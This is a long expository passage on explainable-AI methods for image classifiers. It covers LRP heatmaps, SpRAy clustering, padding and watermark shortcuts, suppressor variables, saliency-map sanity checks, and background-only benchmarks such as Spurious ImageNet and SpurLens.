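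The program scales a landscape photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, for example, to 256 by 192, then adds 32 rows of padding above and 32 below. The network takes a crop 227 pixels on a side, which leaves out 29 of the 256 rows. These 29 rows are all padding, whether the crop comes from the centre or a corner. The remaining 35 rows of padding make up about 15% of the network's input in both training and testing.

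Every row of padding is a copy of the nearest row of the photograph. A tree that reaches the top edge produces vertical stripes in the strip above it, while clear sky continues upwards as a smooth blue band. The band is smoother than real sky because its colour doesn't change from top to bottom. A photograph of an aeroplane in flight often has sky along the bottom edge as well, so it gets a blue band at both ends.

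To find out whether the network used these bands, Lapuschkin and colleagues tried other ways of making the photographs square and compared the aeroplane scores with those for copied edge pixels:

| Method | What is at the border | Average aeroplane score, aeroplane photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | reflected parts of the photograph, such as clouds | lower |
| Cropping | the photograph itself, without padding | lower |
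| Sky-blue padding | one shade of blue, taken from a test photograph | lower, but by less than with cropping |
| Padding in a random colour | one colour per photograph | lower, by much more than with sky blue |
| Random noise | a different random value for each pixel | lowest |

In two example photographs, sky-blue padding even raised the score slightly, although the blue didn't match the actual sky.

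The score fell drastically with random noise, but we can't tell from this how much the blue bands contributed. Noise removes the smooth border and adds sharp detail, which may itself lower the score. Cropping removes the padding but also enlarges whatever is in the middle. The researchers measured changes in the average score, so we also don't know how many aeroplanes the network would have missed.

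The photographs without aeroplanes provide better evidence that the network uses a plain blue border as a cue for aeroplanes. Sky-blue padding raised their aeroplane scores compared with copied edge pixels, whereas mirroring, cropping and noise lowered them. If unfamiliar padding simply disrupted the network, we would expect sky blue to lower the scores too.

Part of this effect may come from the edge between the padding and the photograph. The network responded strongly where two areas of uniform colour met, and a sky-blue strip next to a photograph of real sky creates such an edge. Padding with copied pixels avoids this edge because the strip starts in the same colour as the photograph, so the sky-blue test may partly measure a response that the original padding never caused.

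The position of the padding mattered too. Among the photographs without aeroplanes, padding in a constant colour raised the score more for the roughly 3,800 landscape photographs, padded at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 portrait photographs, padded at the sides. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that photographing an aeroplane in the air means tilting the camera upwards, which keeps rooftops and other objects near the ground out of the picture. But if the training photographs were also mostly landscape, the network had more chances to learn from strips at the top and bottom.

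The padding is partly an artefact cue and partly a context cue. The strips are an artefact because they are not in the photograph, and adding them to a picture with no aeroplane raised the aeroplane score. They also carry context, because they take their blue from the sky, and sky-blue strips raised the score much more than strips of a random colour. Another kind of padding would remove the strips, but the network might still respond to smooth sky in the photograph itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues expected, but did not test, that using the network to monitor the sky with a camera would produce many false alarms.

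### Why the outside-inside ratio missed the padding

The network's outside-inside ratio for aeroplanes is 0.09, the lowest for any class in either model. This seems at first to conflict with a strategy that relies on the border.

One reason is that the padding cluster was small, so an average over all aeroplane photographs can hide it, as the average for horses hid the copyright tag. The ratio would also leave out the padding if the researchers computed it only over the original photograph, since the padded strips lie outside it.

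Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the network uses the border consistently but does not mainly depend on it to recognise aeroplanes. That seems right. Replacing the padding with noise hardly changed the middle of the heatmap, so the network was still responding to the aeroplane. A photo of a bird in flight can also get blue bands at the top and bottom, so a network that relied only on these bands would often confuse birds with aeroplanes.

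SpRAy can miss shortcuts too. The Fisher vector classifier's reliance on clear sky in aeroplane photographs was visible in the t-SNE plot but much less obvious from the eigenvalues. A gap between the eigenvalues shows that a model treats some photographs differently from others, so if a model used the same shortcut on every photograph, its heatmaps could form one large cluster and the shortcut could go unnoticed.

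The method also compares relevance position by position, so tags and padding are easy to find because they are always in roughly the same place. A cue whose position varies between images, such as a chandelier above a chair, would be harder to find with this version of SpRAy. Later versions can use a similarity measure that tolerates shifts, rotations and changes of size.

### Repeating the analysis with newer software

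*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three open-source packages that carry out these steps for current networks. Zennit computes heatmaps and can apply a different LRP rule to each type of layer. CoRelAy clusters the heatmaps and stores intermediate results, so a user can change one step without repeating the others. ViRelAy displays the clusters, photographs and heatmaps together in a web browser.

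Anders and colleagues, who include several of the 2019 researchers, used the packages to recreate the analysis of the Fisher vector classifier. The heatmaps for birds formed one even cloud of points, while those for horses formed a main cloud and several small clusters. All the small clusters they examined contained copyright tags, which differed slightly between clusters. The 2019 researchers had attributed the clusters to the format of the photographs and had also found one for hurdles. The number of strategies found therefore depends partly on how researchers run the analysis, but both analyses found the tag.

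The researchers already knew about the tag, so this was a weak test of whether SpRAy can find something new. A second experiment, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, was more demanding. Anders and colleagues set up ten two-class tasks, each with two versions of the training data, and trained five networks on each version, or 100 in all. One version was unaltered. In the other, half the photographs of one class had a 2-by-2-pixel grey square in the top left corner. For the test, they put the square on every photograph of the other class, so that a network relying on it would give wrong answers.

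The networks trained with the square always did worse on this test than those trained without it, which confirmed that they had learned the shortcut. SpRAy's results were less consistent. The researchers measured how cleanly a straight boundary could separate the clusters, and they treat clean separation as a weak sign of a shortcut. Separation rose considerably in only some of the ten tasks, even though the square was always in the same place and appeared in half the photographs. A low value is therefore poor evidence that a network has no shortcut, although someone looking through the clusters might still notice the square.

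### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Lapuschkin and colleagues thought that pre-training on the larger and more varied ImageNet had protected their network from many of the biases in PASCAL VOC. But pre-training can also introduce new shortcuts.

Many current models start with *unsupervised learning*, which uses images without class labels. One type learns a numerical description of each image, called a *representation*, and developers then train classifiers on these descriptions. Another type, *anomaly detection*, learns what normal images look like and flags those that differ, such as photographs of faulty products.

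Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) examined popular models of both types in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. A model that produces a representation has no "boat" score for LRP to start from, so they developed new techniques. These build on LRP, according to the preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). The researchers found widespread *Clever Hans behaviour*, meaning correct predictions based on a spurious cue. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

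In case studies on medical images and industrial inspection, both the models built on these representations and the anomaly detectors became significantly less accurate when the data changed in plausible ways, such as when the mix of subgroups shifted. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of images from hospital A and 60% of those from hospital B. If 90% of the test images come from hospital A, its accuracy is 91.5%. If each hospital supplies half, its accuracy drops to 77.5%, even though the classifier is no worse on either hospital's images.

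Kauffmann and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the models' *inductive biases*, the tendencies built in by their design and training method, and less to the data. If that is right, a larger and more varied dataset will not always prevent it. A representation can also favour a spurious cue before the model is given any labels, so labels are not the only source of shortcuts.

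## What a heatmap can and cannot establish

Suppose the heatmap for a boat photograph has most of its relevance on the water. One could draw several conclusions from this, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Relevance lies on the water | The total relevance on the water, from a method whose maps change with the model and the class |
| The score depends on the water | The boat score for the same photograph after a change to the water alone |
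| The model would fail without the water | Accuracy on many photographs of boats away from water |

One of these claims can be true of a classifier while the next is false. In the earlier example, the boat contributes 3, the water 2 and the sky −1, for a score of 4. If the classifier reports a boat whenever the score is above zero, removing the water lowers the score to 2, and it still reports a boat.

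LRP can assign relevance to the water even when removing it would not change the output. Suppose the hull and the water each contribute 4 to a unit whose output cannot exceed 4. LRP gives each a relevance of 2, but without the water the output is still 4, because the hull alone contributes that much. The water would affect the output only in a photograph where the hull is hard to see.

### Relevance on pixels that carry no information about the class

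A classifier can also have a good reason to use a background pixel that is unrelated to the class. Take two pixels, with brightness measured from the average so that it can be negative. The pixel on the object combines a signal $s$, which is 1 for boats and −1 for everything else, with the lighting $l$. The pixel in the background records only the lighting:

$$x_1=s+l,\qquad x_2=l$$

The best classifier subtracts the background pixel, $x_2=l$, from the other pixel, $x_1=s+l$. The result is $f=x_1-x_2=s$, which is always right. For a boat in dim light, with $s=1$ and $l=-2$, the pixel values are $x_1=-1$ and $x_2=-2$, so $x_1$ contributes −1 to the score and $x_2$ contributes +2. The epsilon rule assigns the same relevance when $\epsilon$ is near zero. All the positive relevance is therefore on the background pixel, although a classifier that had only this pixel could do no better than guess.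 In bright light, with $l=2$, the contributions are 3 and −2, so the background pixel contributes negatively to the boat score.

Statisticians call $x_2$ a *suppressor variable*. It has no statistical association with the label but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues used examples of this kind to show that the weights of a linear model can be misleading (*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, 2014). They propose replacing each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the example, this gives 1 for the object pixel and 0 for the background pixel.

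Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how a range of explanation methods behave in a more general version. The two pixels have noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$, and the best weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

If the noise on the object pixel is 2.5 times as strong as the noise on the background pixel, and the correlation between the two is 0.9, the background pixel, which is the suppressor, gets a weight 2.25 times as large as the object pixel's. Keeping only the top-ranked pixels would therefore not remove it. Most of the methods gave the suppressor some importance, and those that gave it none all used statistics of the training data, not just the model and one photograph.

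Tests that alter the input also assign importance to the suppressor. Setting the background pixel to its average, zero, changes the score for the boat in dim light from 1 to −1, so the classifier no longer detects the boat. The score depends on that pixel, but the pixel is not a context cue because it has no association with boats. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods that assign importance to suppressors cannot be used to answer questions about confounding, such as whether a copyright tag has become a stand-in for the class.

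Water is clearly not a suppressor in PASCAL VOC, where it appears far more often with boats than without them. Suppressors are a greater problem for the outside-inside ratio, which includes all background relevance, whatever its cause. By this measure, a model that used the surroundings only to correct for lighting would appear to rely on context.

The same problem arises in non-linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, used 40,000 artificial images of Tetris-like shapes on a noisy background. Smoothing the noise made background pixels near a shape useful for cancelling the noise on it. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the classifier with a linear model around one image, then applies a version of the covariance remedy to similar training images. It outperformed the other explanation methods on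 the non-linear tasks, but when the shapes could move and rotate in smoothed noise, simple edge detectors did about as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues also warn that the method needs images that line up with one another, as brain scans do and ordinary photographs usually don't.

### Replacing the model's weights with random numbers

A heatmap is not useful evidence about a classifier if it would look the same for a classifier that had learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down. They did this in 17 steps for Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, and compared the heatmaps at each step with the original. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels,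 then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

The gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to each pixel, changed in both tests. So did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, gave almost the same maps whatever the weights were. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions without using a classifier.

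*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traced part of that last result to a bug that had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. After the bug was fixed, the maps were still identical when only the last layer was random, which is enough to fail the test.

In maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel values, the signs lost any relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible for several more steps. The outline remains because even a random gradient, multiplied by the pixel values, produces a noisy copy of the picture. This matters for LRP because the epsilon rule with a small $\epsilon$ gives nearly the same map. Anyone who looks only at where the relevance is, and not at its sign, could mistake the map of a random network for a sensible explanation.

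The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed.

### Maps that hardly depend on the class

Sixt and colleagues also explained why the alpha-beta rule tends to give similar maps for every class. The cause is clearest with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, when every unit passes on only positive shares of its relevance.

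Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the layer below has 0.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right. If it starts on the right, these figures are reversed. After five layers, the left unit has 0.50016 if the relevance started on the left and 0.49984 if it started on the right. The choice of class affects only where the relevance starts, so "boat" and "car" end up with almost the same map. The epsilon rule avoids this because its shares can be negative. If each unit passes 150% to the unit below and −50% to the other, the difference between the two maps doubles at every layer.

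Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of positive shares behave this way under fairly general conditions, then measured the effect on 200 ImageNet photographs with two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, LRP with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

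The problem also affected $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, one of the settings the 2016 study used for its network, even though this setting allows negative relevance. That network has fewer layers than VGG-16 or ResNet-50, so the effect may have been weaker. But if it occurred, the heatmaps partly show what the lower layers respond to in any photograph, such as the sharp outline of a boat, whichever class the researchers asked about. The Fisher vector maps have less of this problem, because their relevance starts from a separate set of weights for each class and passes through only one more calculation before reaching the patches. The difference in method could therefore have made the network look more focused on objects than it was.

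The composite schemes, which use the epsilon rule near the output, helped only partly. On VGG-16, changing the weights made some areas of the map stronger or weaker but did not bring out different details within them. On ResNet-50, the maps still converged.

### The reply from LRP's developers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected to ranking heatmap methods by how much their maps change when the model's weights are randomized. The group includes several of the people who developed LRP and ran the 2016 comparison. They point out that a map of pure noise gets the best possible score, because it never resembles the previous map. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so they have an unfair advantage in this test.

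Binder and colleagues argue that randomising a network's upper layers should change a good heatmap only a little, because the network still has a lot in common with the original. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, so its relevance should stay low. Units with large outputs also tend to remain influential. If two equally large groups of units are given random weights, and one group's outputs are at least ten times the other's, the weaker group's total contribution matches or exceeds the stronger group's at most about 3% of the time when the stronger group's total is positive. In a ResNet, *skip connections* carry signals past some layers unchanged, and Binder and colleagues found that the class scores before and after randomising a layer were strongly correlated.

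They also compared the methods by blurring the 30 regions per image that each method rated most relevant in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Blurring the regions picked by Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the prediction more than blurring those picked by the gradient methods. They concluded that randomisation can show whether a map responds to the model's weights at all, but not which of two methods is better.

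This is a good answer to the 2018 test, but it doesn't fully answer Sixt and colleagues. Comparing the maps for a cat and a dog involves no random weights, so neither the skip connections nor the leftover structure of the original network can explain why the maps look alike. The blurring test could also miss the problem, because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and a map that highlighted this object for every class would still do well. The problem is more serious in PASCAL VOC, where photographs often show objects from several classes. A simple check is to compute the maps for "boat" and some other class on the same photograph. If they look alike, the map is poor evidence about what makes the classifier answer "boat".

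*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that many of these methods are insensitive to weight changes. It proposes that their maps show which input information the network uses in its decision, not how much each pixel matters. If so, the maps could still reveal that a network uses the water, but ratios of relevance scores would mean little.

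### Objects pasted into scenes

With ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance which region a classifier uses. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a dataset for which this is largely known. They cut out objects of 10 kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into 10 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images of each combination, 100,000 in all, so every object appeared equally often in every scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

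| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10%, so the object classifier and the scene classifier each depend on their own part of the image and do not need the other part. A sound heatmap method should put much more relevance on the dog for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. Grad-CAM showed the largest contrast of the heatmap methods, while Guided Backpropagation highlighted the dog's edges for both classifiers.

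Yang and Kim also varied how useful a dog was as a cue by changing how many scene classes had one pasted into every image. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes had dogs, accuracy was 95% with the dog and 93% without it. The relevance Grad-CAM assigned to the dog closely tracked this drop in importance, but the relevance assigned by the other heatmap methods changed much less. Those methods could therefore highlight the dog whether or not the classifier needed it.

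In the harshest test, Yang and Kim added a dog to a scene and adjusted its pixels until the classifier's scores were almost the same as before. Most methods still gave the dog's region much more relevance in over 80% of the images. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. One reason for caution is that they counted only positive relevance. If parts of the dog raised the score by 5 and other parts lowered it by 5, a correct heatmap would show both, but the positive half would count as a mistake under this measure.

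They did not test LRP, but they did test the gradient multiplied by the pixel values. That method was among those that highlighted the irrelevant dog, so the epsilon rule with a small $\epsilon$ would probably highlight it too.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Even an accurate heatmap is useful only if it leads someone to notice the shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added one of three spurious cues (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one class in the training data. A network counted as relying on the cue if adding it moved more than 85% of other images into that class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for all three cues.

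They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that showed only the cue. The table gives the average similarity (SSIM) for dog photographs with the tag.

| Method | Network relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and integrated gradients averages them along a path from a blank image to the picture. Every method highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. The plain gradient even came closer to the ideal map for the normal network than for the one that relied on the tag. The two kinds of network were easier to tell apart on the hand X-rays, where integrated gradients scored 0.67 for one and 0.46 for the other. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, perhaps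 because a blur has no outline.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious cues.

People who saw only the predictions of a network that relied on such a cue gave it a median rating of 4. The median was 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, with or without the warning, so the heatmaps made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only among people who had the warning and saw results from TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user has chosen, so the user must already suspect the tag to test for it.

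*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure of how well explanations distinguish the two kinds of network, and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, found the copyright tag on horse photographs without looking for it, but they had photographs that contained the tag. A heatmap cannot show a cue that is missing from the test image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a patch added to training images. On a misclassified test image without the patch, Grad-CAM gave no sign of it, whereas a method that traces the prediction back to pixels in the training images did.

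The 2022 study used neither LRP nor clustering of heatmaps. Clustering might help detect a cue that appears in many test images, but it would have the same difficulty with one that appears in none.

### Changing the region and measuring the score

A heatmap is most useful as a hypothesis about what the classifier uses. Researchers can test it by changing the suspected region, leaving the object alone and measuring the score again. But the change can produce an image unlike anything the classifier has seen. Painting the sea grey, for example, removes the water but also adds a large flat area with a sharp border. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists such unnatural inputs among the common reasons for implausible explanations, along with failing to state what replaces the missing part.

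Suppose a boat photograph has a score of 4, which drops to 1 when the water is painted grey. If greying an equally large area with little relevance in the heatmap lowers the score to 2, much of the first drop may come from the grey paint. Replacing the water with sand might lower the score to 2.5. Each replacement gives a different estimate of how much the water matters, so it is best to try several and report all the results. Binder and colleagues used blurred copies because these keep the original colours, but acknowledge that the images are still partly implausible. Grey is not always harmful, since Yang and Kim's object classifier did slightly better on a grey background than on the original scenes.

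Another option is to remove the region from the training images too and retrain the network, so that test images with the gap resemble those it was trained on. But as Yang and Kim point out, this produces a different network from the one being studied. A network trained on images without water will learn to use the hull, which shows that the hull is sufficient to identify a boat but not that the original network relied on it.

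Adding the suspected cue to photographs without the object gives clearer evidence, as it did for the copyright tag and the sky-blue padding. The edit can make an image look unnatural, but there is no obvious reason why that would raise the score for one particular class.

Even this test can mistake a suppressor for a context cue. In the two-pixel example, pasting a dark background pixel into a normally lit picture of something else gives $x_1=-1$ and $x_2=-2$, which raises the score from −1 to +1. An unedited picture taken in the same dim light has $x_1=-3$ and $x_2=-2$, and still scores −1. The false alarm occurs only because the pasted pixel's lighting doesn't match the rest of the picture. For water and boats, the equivalent check is to score a real photograph of empty sea.

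In practice, a heatmap with relevance on the water calls for these steps:

1. Compute the map for another class on the same photograph, to check that the relevance is specific to "boat".
2. Replace the water in several ways, and make the same changes to an equally large region with little relevance.
3. Add water to photographs without boats and see whether the boat score rises.
4. Measure the scores on unedited photographs of water without boats, and of boats without water.

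## Predictions from scenes without the object

A *background-only image* is a photograph from which someone has masked or removed the labelled object, or which never contained it. Researchers use such images to measure two things that are easy to confuse: how much a background reveals about the class, and how much of this an ordinary classifier uses. Let $z$ be an image with the object masked and $y$ the class of the missing object. Then

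$$\text{information}=\max_h P\big(h(z)=y\big),\qquad \text{use}=P\big(f(z)=y\big)$$

where $h$ can be any classifier at all, including one trained on nothing but backgrounds, and $f$ is a classifier trained on whole photographs. Suppose every boat photograph in a collection came from the same harbour. A classifier trained on the backgrounds could identify all the boats from the harbour walls, while one that had learned only hulls would have to guess.

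### Networks trained on backgrounds

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, measured both quantities on ImageNet. They used AlexNet, a close relative of the Caffe network in the 2016 comparison. They made background images by blacking out everything inside the objects' bounding boxes, and trained one network on 289,031 of them, leaving out any in which the boxes covered more than half the picture. They trained other networks on whole photographs and on objects cropped to their boxes, then tested each network on all three versions of the 50,000 validation photographs. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the network's highest-scoring class was correct. Random guessing would give 0.1%.

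| Training images | Tested on whole photographs | Tested on objects | Tested on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.19 | 50.73 | 3.83 |
| Objects | 33.42 | 60.82 | 1.44 |
| Backgrounds | 4.26 | 1.69 | 14.41 |

The background network's 14.41% accuracy is a lower limit on how well the class can be predicted from these images, since a better network might score higher. The ordinary network reached 3.83% on the same images, about a quarter of the background network's accuracy and 38 times the rate expected from guessing. Context may not account for all of that 3.83%, because the network trained on cropped objects reached 1.44% even though its training images contained little background.

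Most of the information in a background is also available from the object. When Zhu and colleagues combined the scores of the object network and the background network, accuracy rose only from 60.82% to 61.75%.

Zhu and colleagues also compared networks with people, after merging the 1,000 classes into 127 that a person could remember. On the blacked-out images, a network trained on backgrounds got 41.65% right and the volunteers 18.36%. On the cropped objects, the volunteers got 81.25% right and a network trained on objects 75.32%. The volunteers' 18.36% is 47 correct answers on only 256 images, but the margin of error, about 5 percentage points, is far too small to explain the gap. However, the network had trained on hundreds of thousands of blacked-out images, while the volunteers only had to be familiar with the classes. The result therefore shows how much one can learn from backgrounds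 with practice, but not that an ordinary network uses them more than people do. Zhu and colleagues give no 127-class background result for the network trained on whole photographs, which that comparison would need.

### What a black rectangle gives away

A blacked-out box hides the object but shows its position, its size and whether it was tall or wide. Several boxes also give some idea of how many objects there were. A tall, narrow rectangle on a table suggests a bottle, for example, and a wide one on a road suggests a bus. A network trained on such images can learn these patterns, so some of the 14.41% may come from the object's size and shape.

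The table gives some evidence of this. The background network's accuracy fell from 14.41% to 4.26% on whole photographs, even though these contain the same backgrounds. The network may have relied on the rectangles, which whole photographs lack. But the objects may also have disrupted a network trained without them, so the drop alone is not conclusive.

Like other artificial edits, the rectangles may disturb the ordinary network's responses, so its 3.83% could instead understate how much it uses context. Cutting along the object's outline would preserve more of the background but reveal the shape even more clearly. The ImageNet-9 benchmark therefore includes a version that covers the whole box with pieces of the surrounding background.

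### Stronger networks name more of the missing objects

In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 networks, all trained on ordinary photographs, on images in which a white patch replaced the object. They used 31,801 ImageNet validation images in which the object covered between 5% and 70% of the picture. ResNet-18 classified 74.3% of the unaltered images correctly and predicted the missing object's class in 0.89% of the altered ones. The corresponding figures were 81.7% and 2.28% for a Wide ResNet-50, and 87.4% and 5.88% for the strongest network, a large ResNeXt-101.

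These percentages cannot be compared directly with Zhu and colleagues' 3.83% for AlexNet. That figure is four times as high as ResNet-18's, even though AlexNet is the weaker network. One likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues kept the photographs with very small objects, while Sehwag and colleagues removed them because most networks still classified them correctly after the masking.

Sehwag and colleagues suggest that the rise from 0.89% to 5.88% may occur because stronger networks make better use of context or exploit biases in the dataset more fully. Some of the rise could also come from objects that the masks missed. In some photographs of ants, for instance, the annotators had not marked every ant. To account for such errors, Sehwag and colleagues compare each network with ResNet-18, assuming that the errors affect all networks. But they may not affect them equally, because a stronger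 network is more likely to recognise an unmarked ant. The strongest network was also trained on far more photographs, so its result doesn't separate the effect of its size from that of its data.

Stronger networks would not necessarily depend more on context even if the whole rise came from it. Sehwag and colleagues also kept the object and replaced the background with plain white or a texture. Accuracy fell for all the networks, but less for the stronger ones. In a similar test on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, accuracy dropped from 95% to 75% on white and to 46% on textures. On Caltech101, an older collection of object photographs, it dropped from 94% to 85% on white and to 74% on textures.

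The two trends are compatible. Suppose a network needs 4 units of evidence to name a class. A weak network gets 3 from a typical object and 1.5 from its background, so it succeeds only when it has both. A strong network gets 6 from the object and 3 from the background. It no longer needs the background to recognise the object, but it will name the object more often when the object is absent, because an unusually revealing background can now supply 4 units by itself.

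### Why a forced choice hides the error

Low accuracy on background-only images can also result from having to choose one class when several fit the background. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 classes, and open water fits many of them. Suppose a network responds strongly to water and gives "speedboat", "catamaran", "canoe" and "container ship" a score of 3 each, and every other class a score of −4. If the missing object is equally likely to be any of the four, top-1 accuracy will be only 25%, even though the water raised the score for the correct class every time.

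A forced choice can also make the error look worse than it is. The network converts its scores $f_1,\dots,f_{1000}$ into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

In the example, each of the four boat classes gets a probability of about 20%. If the network lowered all 1,000 scores by 7 because it found no object, the probabilities would not change. They show only how well each class fits relative to the others. An empty sea may therefore get the label "speedboat" only because the other labels fit even worse.

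When a classifier has a separate yes-or-no output for each class, as in PASCAL VOC, the formula $1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns a score of 3 for "speedboat" into a probability of 95%, and a score of −4 into 2%. For a picture of empty sea, the correct answer to "Is there a boat?" is no, so a classifier that answers "yes" is wrong. In the masking experiments, however, naming the missing boat counts as a success.

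### Photographs that never contained the object

Photographs taken without the object avoid both the rectangle and the leftover pieces. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, collected such photographs for 100 ImageNet classes. They started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Its score for a class is a weighted sum of 2,048 features. For each class, they used principal component analysis to find the combinations of weighted features that vary most among the training photographs. This splits the score for class $k$ into parts:

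$$f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{constant}$$

One part may be large for photographs that show a hummingbird's throat, and another for photographs that show a bird feeder. To see what a part responds to, the program starts from a plain grey image and changes it to make that part as large as possible. A person then looks at this image, the five training photographs for which the part is largest, and a Grad-CAM heatmap for each picture. If all of these indicate that the part responds to something other than the object, it counts as a spurious feature. Checking all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours and, after a second person reviewed the results, gave 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

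Neuhaus and colleagues then searched the nine million photographs in OpenImages for ones that show the cue without the object. Four different networks labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeders labelled as hummingbirds had bees on them, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The jet of water in photographs of fountains led to the label "fireboat", and houses along a river were a cue for "gondola".

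The finished benchmark, *Spurious ImageNet*, has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. It measures how well a network separates them from real test photographs of the class:

$$\text{AUC}_k=P\big(p_k(x)>p_k(x')\big)$$

Here $x$ is a random test photograph of class $k$, and $x'$ is a random photograph with the cue but no object. A perfect network scores 1, and one that cannot distinguish the two groups scores 0.5. The score partly avoids the problem with forced choices because it compares the probability for a scene without the object to the probability for a real example.

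ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, had an average AUC of 0.803 when trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes alone, so it gave the higher probability to the photograph without the object in about one pair in five. Pre-training on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes raised the average to 0.910. The larger version has classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a feeder is no longer good evidence for "hummingbird" during pre-training. The gain remained after fine-tuning on the original 1,000 classes, when "bird feeder" was no longer a possible answer. Networks pre-trained on other very large collections scored between 0.88 and 0.92 in the main results.

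These figures don't measure how often a network would misclassify ordinary scenes. Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four test networks had mislabelled it, so the benchmark is deliberately hard. It is even harder for the original ResNet-50, which scored 0.630, because that network's own features guided the search.

### Asking a multimodal model whether the object is there

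Multimodal language models accept images as well as text and answer in words, so researchers can ask them whether a picture contains a boat. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked such questions about photographs without the object. They compared scenes containing something that usually appears with the object to scenes without it.

For each object, GPT-4 proposed up to 32 companions, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked the photographs by how clearly they showed each companion. The researchers asked the model three versions of the yes-or-no question about the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking, and kept the companion that made the largest difference to its answers. The table gives the percentage of false "yes" answers, averaged over the classes in two collections. One of them, COCO, contains everyday scenes with 80 labelled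 types of object.

| Model | COCO, with companion | COCO, without | ImageNet, with companion | ImageNet, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 13.5 | 1.8 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 6.8 | 0.3 | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 18.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.2 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

False reports were between 5 and 26 times as frequent with the companion present as without it. The low rates without it rule out a general tendency to answer "yes". The newest model, Qwen3.5, did best on COCO but had the highest rate of false reports on ImageNet.

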